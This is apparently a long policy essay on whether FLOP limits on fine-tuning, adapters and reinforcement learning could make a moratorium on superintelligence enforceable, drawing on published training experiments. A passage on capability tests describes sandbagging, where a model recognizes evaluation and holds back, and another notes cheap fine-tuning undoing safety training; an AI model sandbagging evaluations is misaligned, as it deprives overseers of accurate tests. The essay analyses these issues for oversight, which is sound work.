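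Random checks help with large projects. If Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 picks projects in proportion to their compute, a mislabeled project that uses 10 percent of the non-capabilities compute has a 4 percent chance (0.9^30) of not being sampled. For one that uses 1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. A single fine-tuning job would almost never be sampled. A reviewer would also have to notice that the sampled project's description was false.

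AI Futures Project has a better answer for safety research, which is to have companies publish the code and results from the compute reserved for it, with few exceptions. A company would have little reason to use that compute for capabilities research, because it would pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that it had published everything. This wouldn't work for customer fine-tuning, because the training data is private. A hospital, for example, won't publish its patients' records to show a regulator what its adapter is for.

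The same proposal includes an alternative that fits customer work better. Auditors would estimate how much a company could gain by building what it learned into its frontier models. A provider that trained a helpdesk adapter and kept it separate would gain almost nothing, regardless of motive. Auditors would have to track the data and the adapter after the job ended, which is laborious, but they wouldn't have to judge intentions.

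A moratorium would make the definitions matter more. Under a 15 percent cap, a company can count a doubtful job as capabilities work and drop something else to stay under the cap, which is partly why Dean and Larsen can leave the boundary vague. A moratorium would set that share at or near zero, so every doubtful job would be either legal or a violation. Lawyers for the provider and the inspectors would argue over the edge cases that Dean and Larsen set aside.

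### Late, inaccurate or misleading tests

Capability tests come after training. Loss is a partial exception because, as Kaplan notes, developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it helps little with adapters or RL. Waiting for a test is tolerable when a provider can delete a bad adapter, but difficult when new versions come quickly. Cursor already checks whether each new version of Composer has become worse, but a regulator would have to test about 1,750 versions a year for excessive capability.

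The tests may also be poor. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, pointed out in a request for research proposals that rules based on capability depend on accurate evaluations, and judged that evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected.

Even a good test can give a false result if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A company might train it to do so, or the model might recognize the test and hold back on its own. Pachocki expects models to get better at telling when someone is evaluating them, and expects today's main methods of auditing their behavior to get worse. This is one of his reasons for wanting common limits. AI Futures Project is more hopeful about catching companies that sandbag. Under its proposal, auditors would fine-tune the model on tasks where they suspected it of holding back, since a model that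 already has a skill should show it after a little training. Automated auditors would also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

Under this remedy, auditors would be fine-tuning the model too, so even a treaty that froze the weights on every inference cluster would need to let inspectors change a copy somewhere else. Checking a small adapter could easily use more compute than training it did. Providers have trained hundreds of thousands of custom models, and regulators couldn't examine more than a few of them this closely. They would need a quick way to decide which updates to test, and the compute an update used is one of the few things they could know beforehand.

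## How much capability one small update can add

Sorting updates by compute works only if small updates have small effects. The MIRI draft would let a provider run a job nearly 800 times the size of the support-ticket job without telling anyone. Researchers have greatly improved a model's mathematical ability with a job about twice the size of the ticket job. The same team then used over fifty times as much compute and gained almost nothing more. An update's effect depends on its size, its training data and especially the model it starts from.

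### Three effects

An update can add *new general ability*, so that the model solves kinds of problems it could not solve before, however often it tried. It can also make an *existing ability usable*, which researchers call elicitation. For example, a model that found the right answer once in fifty tries now finds it most of the time. Or it can *remove safeguards*, the training that makes a model refuse requests such as help with a weapon.

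A treaty against superintelligence is mainly meant to stop new general ability, but it also has to cover some elicitation. If a model used to do excellent AI research once in fifty tries and can now do it reliably, it has become more dangerous, even if it has gained no new ability.

Removing safeguards lets people misuse abilities the model already had, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to superintelligence. Since 2023, several teams have found that fine-tuning jobs using very little compute can undo much of a model's safety training, sometimes when the customer didn't intend it. A FLOP limit low enough to prevent this would ban nearly all fine-tuning, so providers would have to keep using tests and filters to deal with it, with or without a moratorium.

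### Equal pretraining, unequal scores

Kaplan bases much of his case against a loss limit on models that have nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the losses and the scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column of the table below comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on one scale using results from 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit

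score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Capability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), or "3.6" | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
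| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

The two companies measure loss on different text (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so loss comparisons are meaningful only within a company.

These gains are large. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the faster rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 19 months of progress, and the 10.5 points between the first and last Sonnet equal about nine months. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, which makes the two gains equal to 16 and nine months of progress. By their conversion, o3 can complete tasks that take people about 15 times as long as those GPT-4o can complete.

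So training after pretraining can be worth a year or more of progress, but the comparison doesn't show that one small update can add that much. Neither company has published the compute behind these steps, and almost a year of work separates GPT-4o from o3. Part of the gain also comes from extra computation on every question, because a reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it replies. In the charts OpenAI published with o1, about 100 times as much computation per answer raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from roughly 20 to 80 percent. The line for RL compute was about half as steep, so on that trend the same rise through training alone would take some 10,000 times as much RL compute.

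The losses were also flat only during a particular period. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining is contributing much more again, and a moratorium would stop that contribution. But post-training is probably still helping. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have losses of 0.250 and 0.248 and index scores of 169.9 and 174.6. The score rose nearly five points in two months, about four months' progress at Epoch's rate, with almost no change in loss.

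### What reasoning training cost

Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind o1 took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it on. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Epoch thinks performance would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining.

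Outsiders estimate that GPT-4o's pretraining took a few times 10^25 FLOP. The ceiling for o1's reasoning training, ten percent of that, would be a few times 10^24, well over the MIRI draft's 10^23 limit for post-training. Epoch also estimated that reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. That is at least 250-fold a year, so growth had to slow once reasoning compute caught up with pretraining. In July 2025 xAI described its RL for Grok 4 as training "at pretraining scale". Frontier companies' current reasoning runs are therefore probably far too large for any small-training allowance.

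R1-Zero is much closer to the limits, and DeepSeek has published more about it. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its pretrained model V3, without first training it to imitate worked examples. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 10 percent to 71 percent after 8,000 steps.

In 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero took 101,000 hours on H800 chips, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, and cost $202,000. At the chip speed that MIRI's drafters assume, this would be

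101,000 × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a ceiling, because chips work far below that speed when they generate text. Counting tokens gives a better estimate of the arithmetic. Thinking Machines works out from the published settings that training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 5.3 million attempts. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter, so if attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, the run took

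8 × (37 × 10^9) × (5.3 × 10^6) × 8,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The 8,000 is an assumption. Attempts grew from a few hundred tokens to more than 10,000 as the model learned to think for longer. The treatment of R1-Zero under the MIRI draft depends on such details:

| Basis for the estimate | FLOP | Status as post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts averaging 6,000 tokens | 9.5 × 10^21 | No report needed |
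| Attempts averaging 8,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10^22 | Report and approval |
| Chip-hours at the drafters' speed | 3.6 × 10^23 | Banned |
| One-fifth of V3's pretraining, Epoch's estimate | about 6 × 10^23 | Banned |

Epoch's estimate of one-fifth looks too high compared with DeepSeek's own figures, which show that R1-Zero used less than 4 percent of V3's chip-hours. But the draft counts operations, not chip-hours, so the token estimates matter most. They place one of the most important training runs of 2025 almost exactly at the threshold between work that nobody has to report and work that needs approval from two governments.

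### A thousand examples

Training a model to copy one that already reasons well takes far less compute than having it discover how to reason through RL. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues (*s1*) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At the drafters' chip speed, that is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about twice the ticket job and 1/400 of the level at which supervision begins.

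The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The fine-tuned one solved 15, and 17 when a program made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 49 to about 60 percent. With only 30 AIME problems, luck could explain two or three of the extra correct answers, but not all of them.

Muennighoff's team also trained on the full pool of 59,000 examples from which they had picked the thousand. This took 394 chip-hours instead of 7, and the model solved one more AIME problem than the version trained on the thousand, with neither model's thinking time adjusted. The examples seem to have taught the model to use mathematics it already knew, by working slowly and checking its steps, and a thousand were enough for that. If they had been teaching it new mathematics, 58,000 more should have helped a lot.

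The reasoning used in the update came from a stronger model, so the update transferred ability between models without raising the level of the best one available. Someone using a weak open model could gain a lot from such a job, but the owner of the world's best model has no better model to copy.

### Thirteen numbers

Treaty drafters might hope to limit updates by the size of the file they leave behind. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show why this wouldn't work for RL. An ordinary rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million numbers. They shrank the adapter by fixing nearly everything in it in advance:

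W = W0 + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from breaking W0 down into its most important directions. The P matrices are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the short list v, which many layers can share.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on 8,523 hard mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and averaged its scores over six mathematics tests:

| Numbers trained | Size of update | Average score |
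|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | about 200 kB | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | about 15 GB | 55.2% |

A 392-byte update achieved 87 percent of the gain from changing every weight. The compute needed for training did not shrink in proportion, because the computer still had to generate the attempts and propagate the error back through the whole model. Based on the published settings, one run took at most about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or four ticket jobs. A FLOP limit would at least count this kind of update, while a limit on file size would miss it.

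The paper's main result is less secure. The paper reports that an update of 13 numbers raised the model's score on grade-school word problems from 76 to 91 percent, but its table for the harder training lists the untrained model at 88.2 percent on the same problems, a figure taken from earlier work. If that baseline is right, the model had little room to improve.

The result has other, more important limits. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Fine-tuning on worked answers also did much worse than RL with so few parameters. Training 13 parameters this way raised the model's score from 76 to 83 percent, and training 120 raised it only to 84, while RL with 120 reached 95. However,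 larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get near the full gain, and the largest models tested were far smaller than those on a commercial inference cluster.

### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

For some years engineers regarded LoRA as a substitute for full fine-tuning that took less compute but worked less well. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) drew the conclusion in its title from experiments on programming and mathematics. In 2025 Thinking Machines chose the best learning rate for each rank and found that whether LoRA does worse depends on how much information the training supplies.

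Supervised text supplies a lot. A typical model's loss is about one bit per token, so a dataset holds at most about one bit per token that is new to the model. Earlier research suggests that a network can store around two bits per parameter. The support-ticket adapter, with 270 million numbers, then has room for

2 × (270 × 10^6) = 540 million bits

The 10 million tokens in the tickets contain at most 10 million bits, and the adapter can hold more than fifty times that much. In Thinking Machines' tests, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning in such cases, provided the adapter covered all the model's layers and the batches weren't too large. The largest unsupervised job under the MIRI draft, full fine-tuning on 24 billion tokens, could involve 24 billion bits of data, over forty times what this adapter can hold. With that much data, LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning, though it keeps learning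 slowly. Biderman's experiments included training on billions of tokens, so their results are fairly consistent with Thinking Machines'.

RL supplies very little information. In the usual methods, an attempt a thousand tokens long gets a single score, which carries about one bit. At that rate, all 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training supplied about 660 kilobytes, less than many phone photos. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters learned mathematics by RL as well as full fine-tuning did. It used a Llama model for this test because Qwen's pretraining had included material that helps with mathematics. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning gave nearly identical results, including on AIME problems outside the training set. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero.

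A treaty that allowed adapters and banned full fine-tuning would therefore make it harder to add large amounts of new knowledge to a model, but it would barely hinder the RL that produced most of the gains in Kaplan's comparison.

### Did the model already have the ability?

If RL only brings out abilities that models learned in pretraining, a moratorium on pretraining sets a limit on their capability, and post-training can at most move them closer to it. There may be no such limit if RL can also create new abilities.

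*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* offers some support for the ceiling. A 26-byte update cannot hold much mathematics, so the knowledge must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mainly change the style of the model's answers, for example by making them longer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues used RL with scores assigned at random, which contain no information about mathematics. This still raised a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 by 21.4 points on a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct scores. Random scores did little for Llama, so the gain seems to depend on behavior Qwen learned in pretraining.

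*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the fullest case for the ceiling. It gives models many tries at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any try succeeds. Suppose the original model has a 2 percent chance per try. In 256 tries, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^256 ≈ 99.4 percent

After RL, the same model might succeed on 60 percent of single tries, but it could already solve the problem before RL. With enough tries, the original models in the study caught up with their RL-trained versions and then overtook them, because RL had made some rare but correct approaches even rarer. Six common RL methods gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

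AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of tries will sometimes be right by luck. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models on recent AIME problems, even with many tries.

Another objection is that the RL runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its success rate on single tries rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks that the original failed no matter how many times it tried. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, and longer training added little in the parts of mathematics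 where it was already strong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can give a model abilities its base model lacks, if a curriculum controls which problems it practices on.

Both sides are probably right about different amounts of training. Short runs on familiar subjects mostly bring out existing ability, while long runs on unfamiliar tasks can add new ability. The Nvidia run took about 16,000 H100-hours, which is at most 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and probably far less, because chips work inefficiently on such a small model. Processing the same number of tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 47 times as many operations. Training that adds this kind of ability is therefore much more likely to fit under a limit of 10^22 FLOP for small models than for the large ones that worry MIRI.

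The dispute also matters less for a treaty than for research. In programming, mathematics and some kinds of hacking, a computer can check answers automatically. An operator with a large inference cluster could therefore run a model 256 times without updating it and keep the attempt that worked. This gives much of the benefit of RL but uses more compute per answer. Freezing the weights would increase the compute these abilities require but would not remove them. Where nobody can easily recognize a good answer, as in choosing a research direction, a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is of little use, and an update that made it reliable would be a real change.

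### Dangerous specialties and ordinary customers

An update could also be dangerous by making a model expert in one field. OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss-120B in August 2025 by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk in those fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than existing open models.

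This is reassuring about that model, but the result may not hold for later ones. o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, a gap of about two years at Epoch's rate. If fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the same effort applied to a much stronger model would produce a much stronger specialist. Someone would have to repeat the test for each new generation.

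Knowledge that a model never had is harder to add. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models withstood up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on such material much better than models protected by other methods. That much fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula, almost exactly the compute of one ticket job. The MIRI draft's unsupervised tier allows hundreds of times more compute, so this result is evidence only about very small updates.

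Most customer jobs, such as the support tickets or Indeed's messages to job seekers, are narrower than any of these experiments. Even Harvey's legal model, which OpenAI trained on about 10 billion tokens of case law, was meant to improve only at American law. Training the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model on that much text would take 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, 170 times the most that s1 could have used. Yet s1 improved general reasoning more than the legal model did.

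The commercial services don't limit customers to narrow work, though. s1 used two to ten times the minimum number of examples that Google recommends, and AWS's reinforcement fine-tuning accepts twice as many prompts as one of Thinking Machines' mathematics experiments used. A customer could use the same service, and about the same amount of compute, to improve a model's general reasoning as to make a polite helpdesk assistant.

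### Which sizes matter, and for which models

The published experiments cover a range of more than 100,000 to one:

| Update | Starting model | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, copying a stronger model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | At most 2.5 × 10^19 | AIME from 27 to 50 percent |
| RL on 196 numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | At most 5 × 10^19 | Six-test average from 40 to 53 percent |
| R1-Zero, RL without examples | DeepSeek-V3 | About 10^22 | AIME from 10 to 71 percent |
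| o1, reasoning training | Probably GPT-4o | Up to a few times 10^24 | GPQA Diamond from 48 to 77 percent |

For a well-pretrained model with little or no reasoning training, 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP is enough for a large improvement in mathematics. About 10^22 FLOP was enough to turn a near-frontier model of late 2024 into one of the best open reasoning models of early 2025. An unsupervised tier that reaches 10^22 FLOP would therefore allow updates with large effects. A somewhat lower limit would not help much, because the s1 recipe would take only about 8 × 10^20 FLOP on a model with a trillion active parameters.

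The leading models of late 2026 have already had far more of this training. They have already made the easy gains from learning to think before answering, and further RL has diminishing returns. A customer's 10^20 FLOP of RL on Fable 5.2 would very likely add little general ability, though it might help a good deal with some narrow task that Anthropic never trained for. The effect of 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP is much less certain. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute produced Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5, which could have come from a run of that size or one a thousand times larger.

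On the day a moratorium begins, an AI company may well have a new model that has finished pretraining but has had no RL. Larsen and colleagues' worry about post-training applies most strongly to such a model, because a given amount of post-training would add the most capability there. The MIRI draft applies the same limits to it as to a finished model that has been serving customers for a year. A treaty could instead allow small updates only to models that were already in public service, and seal the unfinished ones. Customers would lose almost nothing, since hardly any of them fine-tune unfinished models, apart from those who use early checkpoints such as Amazon's.

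## Whether many small updates add up to a large one

A limit on each training job doesn't stop a provider from running more jobs. A thousand small updates applied in turn to one model might make it as capable as a single large, banned training run would. Later updates might instead damage what the model learned from earlier ones. Published experiments include examples of both outcomes.

### The arithmetic of rank

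The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can push its output. A rank-16 adapter can change an 8,192-wide weight matrix in only 16 directions, which looks like a firm limit on what it can do. But the limit applies to one adapter at a time. For any two matrices X and Y,

rank(X + Y) ≤ rank(X) + rank(Y)

so k merged updates of rank r can have a combined rank of up to kr. Since 8,192 / 16 = 512, merging 512 adapters could in principle change the matrix in every direction, as full fine-tuning can. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of adapter methods, makes the same point about sums of low-rank updates.

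Training all 512 adapters would take little computation. If each took as much as the ticket job, the total would be about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly two-thirds of what the MIRI draft allows in one unreported run.

That suggests rank is a poor measure of learning. A matrix of random numbers almost always has full rank, but adding a large one to a model's weights would wreck the model. Yet Morris and colleagues considerably improved a model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers. Rank limits which changes are possible, but training still has to find a useful one. Updates can also overlap or cancel. If two rank-16 adapters are identical, their sum still has rank 16, and if one exactly reverses the other, their sum is zero.

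Experiments show that an adapter's rank and its accuracy are only loosely related. In *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026), averaging eight rank-32 adapters produced an adapter of rank up to 256. It was about two percentage points more accurate than a single adapter, although its possible rank was eight times as high.

Gurung and Campbell (2026) explain in *Bi-Phase Training* that the gradient from a single input has a rank of at most one, because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Plain gradient descent trains a model by adding up a huge number of these gradients, so small updates can certainly add up to a capable model. It is less obvious that they still do when each one comes from a separate job that ends with a merge.

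### Training by repeated merging

Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *ReLoRA*. They trained a model in the ordinary way for a while, then froze its weights, trained a rank-128 adapter for several thousand steps, merged it into the weights and started a new one. After each merge they cleared 99 percent of the optimizer's running averages, which would otherwise have pushed the new adapter in the old one's direction. They also dropped the learning rate to zero and raised it again over the next 50 to 100 steps.

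A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens by repeatedly merging adapters and restarting reached a perplexity of 17.27, compared with 16.83 for ordinary training (lower is better). Training a single adapter without restarting gave 18.23, so repeated merging closed about two-thirds of the gap between single-adapter and ordinary training.

The method is sensitive to its settings, though. On a smaller model, merging without the other adjustments gave no benefit. Merging every 100 steps worked less well than merging every few thousand, although it allows a higher total rank. The initial ordinary training was also important, and it took up a third of the steps in the best 1.3-billion-parameter run. Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, left it out when they trained a 350-million-parameter model, and the perplexity was 29.99 instead of 19.43. Weiss,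 Africa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating ReLoRA*, also left it out. Their 11-million-parameter model did almost as well as one trained the ordinary way, but their 66-million-parameter model fell further behind.

Newer methods do better than ReLoRA. Gurung and Campbell combine repeated merging with two short lists of trained numbers that rescale every row and column of the weight matrix, so each update can be high-rank. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, its loss was 0.0271 higher than with ordinary training, compared with 0.0656 higher for ReLoRA. *GaLore* uses no adapter and instead has the optimizer work with a low-rank version of the gradient. It almost matched ordinary training on a 7-billion-parameter model.

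Repeated merging of adapters failed in the largest test. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight chips. Merging rank-16 adapters repeatedly had worked on models below a billion parameters, but at 120 billion the training diverged, meaning the loss got out of control. Shravan tried several fixes and then gave up on merging. The report doesn't isolate the cause, but the large model may have needed changes of much higher rank than each adapter could supply between merges.

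| Method | Model size | Perplexity compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLoRA after an ordinary start (Lialin and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | 2.6 percent higher |
| ReLoRA without an ordinary start (Shivagunde and colleagues) | 350 million | 54 percent higher |
| ReLoRA (Gurung and Campbell) | 1.5 billion | 6.8 percent higher |
| Bi-Phase Training (Gurung and Campbell) | 1.5 billion | 2.7 percent higher |
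| *GaLore* | 7 billion | 0.3 percent higher |
| Repeated merging (Shravan) | 120 billion | Training diverged |

Models with similar perplexity can differ more on other tests. In Gurung and Campbell's tests, their model averaged 48.8 percent after 10 billion tokens, slightly above the ordinary model's 47.7 percent. After 100 billion tokens, it averaged 52.8 percent, below the ordinary model's 54.3 percent. Shivagunde and colleagues found that ranking low-rank methods by perplexity didn't predict their ranking on other tests.

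The results with an ordinary start are the most relevant to a moratorium, because any model on an inference cluster has already had trillions of tokens of ordinary training. Small updates are therefore more likely to add up to a large one than the results from scratch suggest. However, these researchers trained on the same kind of text throughout, whereas a provider's updates might cover a new subject every week.

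Repeated merging also saves little computation. Gurung and Campbell calculate that their method needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic of full training, roughly the same as LoRA. A provider that reproduced a large run through small updates would still need most of the large run's computation, and inspectors could see this by adding up the computation used in every update to the model.

### Merging models trained apart

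In ReLoRA each adapter starts from the model that the previous one left behind. Customers' adapters all start from the same base model and know nothing of each other. Suppose a provider merged a bank's adapter and an airline's into one matrix. For an input x from the bank, the matrix would then produce

(W0 + B1A1 + B2A2)x = W0x + B1A1x + B2A2x

The last term is the airline's adapter acting on a banking question, a kind of input absent from its training data. This does no harm if A2x is close to zero. If the adapters' directions were random, a rank-16 adapter would respond to about 16/8,192, or 0.2 percent, of the input's squared length. One extra adapter would hardly matter, but the shares for 511 of them would add up to about 100 percent. Real inputs tend to share a few dominant directions, so interference could become a problem with far fewer adapters.

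Researchers do find such interference. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) traces it to conflicts in the last layers of the network and concludes that adapters can't be assumed to add up. *Saliency-Aware Model Merging* (2026) warns that naive merging can make a model stop working properly, because each adapter concentrates its changes in so few directions. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) tested image classifiers on eight tasks and found that the longer each model trains on its own task, the worse the merged model performs. The effect is weaker for higher-rank adapters. An adapter that a provider has trained extensively for one customer may therefore merge poorly into a shared model.

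Merging can still help, up to a point. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the loss after merging k specialist models with

loss = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of merging gets below, and A and b are constants. If b is close to zero, going from one specialist to six removes five-sixths of the loss above the floor, and going from six to a hundred removes less than another sixth. The measurements show the same pattern, with most of the gain arriving by the fifth or sixth model. Larger base models have a lower floor but reach it with fewer specialists.

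Training half a million helpdesk adapters takes as much computation as pre-training, but merging them would give nothing like the same result. Even the modest gains from merging are hard to keep in a small file. *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) improved on earlier ways of combining several adapters into one low-rank adapter, but the result still performed worse than merging at full size.

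Adapters combine much better if they are merged often. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks from Scratch with Parallel Low-Rank Adapters*, gave each of several computers its own adapter and its own share of the data. After a short period of training, the system averaged the adapters, merged the average into the main model and sent the new version back to every computer for another round. On image models this was competitive with ordinary training, though it needed 40 percent more examples. Training and merging one adapter at a time did not match ordinary training. However, the system drew all the data from the same source and kept every computer working from the same model, which is not the case when thousands of unrelated customers each have an adapter for their own purpose.

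### What gets lost along the way

When a provider fine-tunes a model on airline questions, the loss measures only the answers to those questions, so it doesn't penalize a change that ruins the model's answers about bank loans. Performance on earlier tasks can then drop sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (November 2026) describes it as a persistent challenge when developers train a language model on one task after another.

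*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can lose something it has learned. A new example may push directly against it, or many updates may each weaken it slightly. The gradual loss is the greater worry for a provider that updates a model every day, because a test after any single update might not detect it.

Their account also covers loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned a lot becomes worse at learning anything new. Each update alters the internal structure that later learning signals have to pass through, and over time less of the signal gets through. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested for this in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The researchers trained the models on several other languages, then measured how well they could still learn Vietnamese.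 Models of every size eventually got worse at learning. Larger models could train for longer before this happened, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the amount of training.

Loss of plasticity seems a weaker obstacle to adding up small updates than forgetting. The same study found it in models trained on an unchanging mixture of languages, so it affects one long run too. Commercial models are hundreds of times larger than the ones in the study, and nobody has shown when a model that large would lose plasticity.

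The training data can get worse as well. If a provider trains a model on its own answers, the next version learns from whatever the last one happened to write. Suppose the model uses some rare but correct approach once in 10,000 answers, and the provider collects 10,000 answers for training. The chance that the approach doesn't appear even once is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37 percent

If a rare approach doesn't appear in the text one version of a model generates, the next version has no example to learn it from, and after several rounds many rare approaches may be lost. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 and named it model collapse. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its previous version, and its output deteriorated. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data prevented most of the damage.

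A model that learns from customers has some protection, because their reactions bring information from outside the model. But those reactions can mislead, as Cursor found when its model learned to put off risky edits. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies when a small model that learns from user feedback on the job improves and when it decays.

### Learning without forgetting

Developers have long been able to reduce forgetting simply by mixing some old examples into each new batch. Other methods penalize changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or train the updated model to keep giving its old answers on old subjects. These all help, but they need extra data or computation.

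Several teams found that the choice of training method also makes a large difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, and found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting across tasks and models. *RL's Razor* (2025) reached the same conclusion and argued that RL has the advantage because it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on its own current attempts.

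The likely reason is that on-policy training moves the model less. Researchers measure the movement by KL divergence, which compares the new and old probabilities of each possible answer:

KL = Σ p_new × log(p_new / p_old)

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 69.9 percent of the time, correctly in its own words 30 percent of the time, and correctly in an expert's words 0.1 percent of the time. RL can remove the wrong answers and leave the two correct ones in their old proportions, which gives a KL divergence of −log(0.301), or 1.2. Imitating only the expert's answer gives −log(0.001), or 6.9. Both methods make the model answer correctly, but imitation changes it far more and is more likely to harm its other skills.

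*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a sequence of small updates can replace one large training run. The researchers trained vision-language models on a series of tasks, one after another. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot earlier tasks, while those trained with RL retained them and ended up performing about as well as models trained on all the tasks together.

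RL needs a way to score answers, which a provider often doesn't have. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get a similar benefit from expert examples alone. One copy of the model, with an expert's example in its prompt, acts as the teacher. Another copy, the student, answers without the example, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own answers, the training is on-policy. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) supports this with a mathematical theory and small experiments. In one, a model that learned algebra and then probability kept its algebra with self-distillation but lost some of it with supervised fine-tuning.

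So forgetting doesn't reliably prevent accumulation. These experiments covered only a handful of tasks, and gradual forgetting over hundreds of updates might still be too much for the newer methods to prevent. But a treaty that relied on forgetting to keep small updates from adding up would depend on a problem that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to solve.

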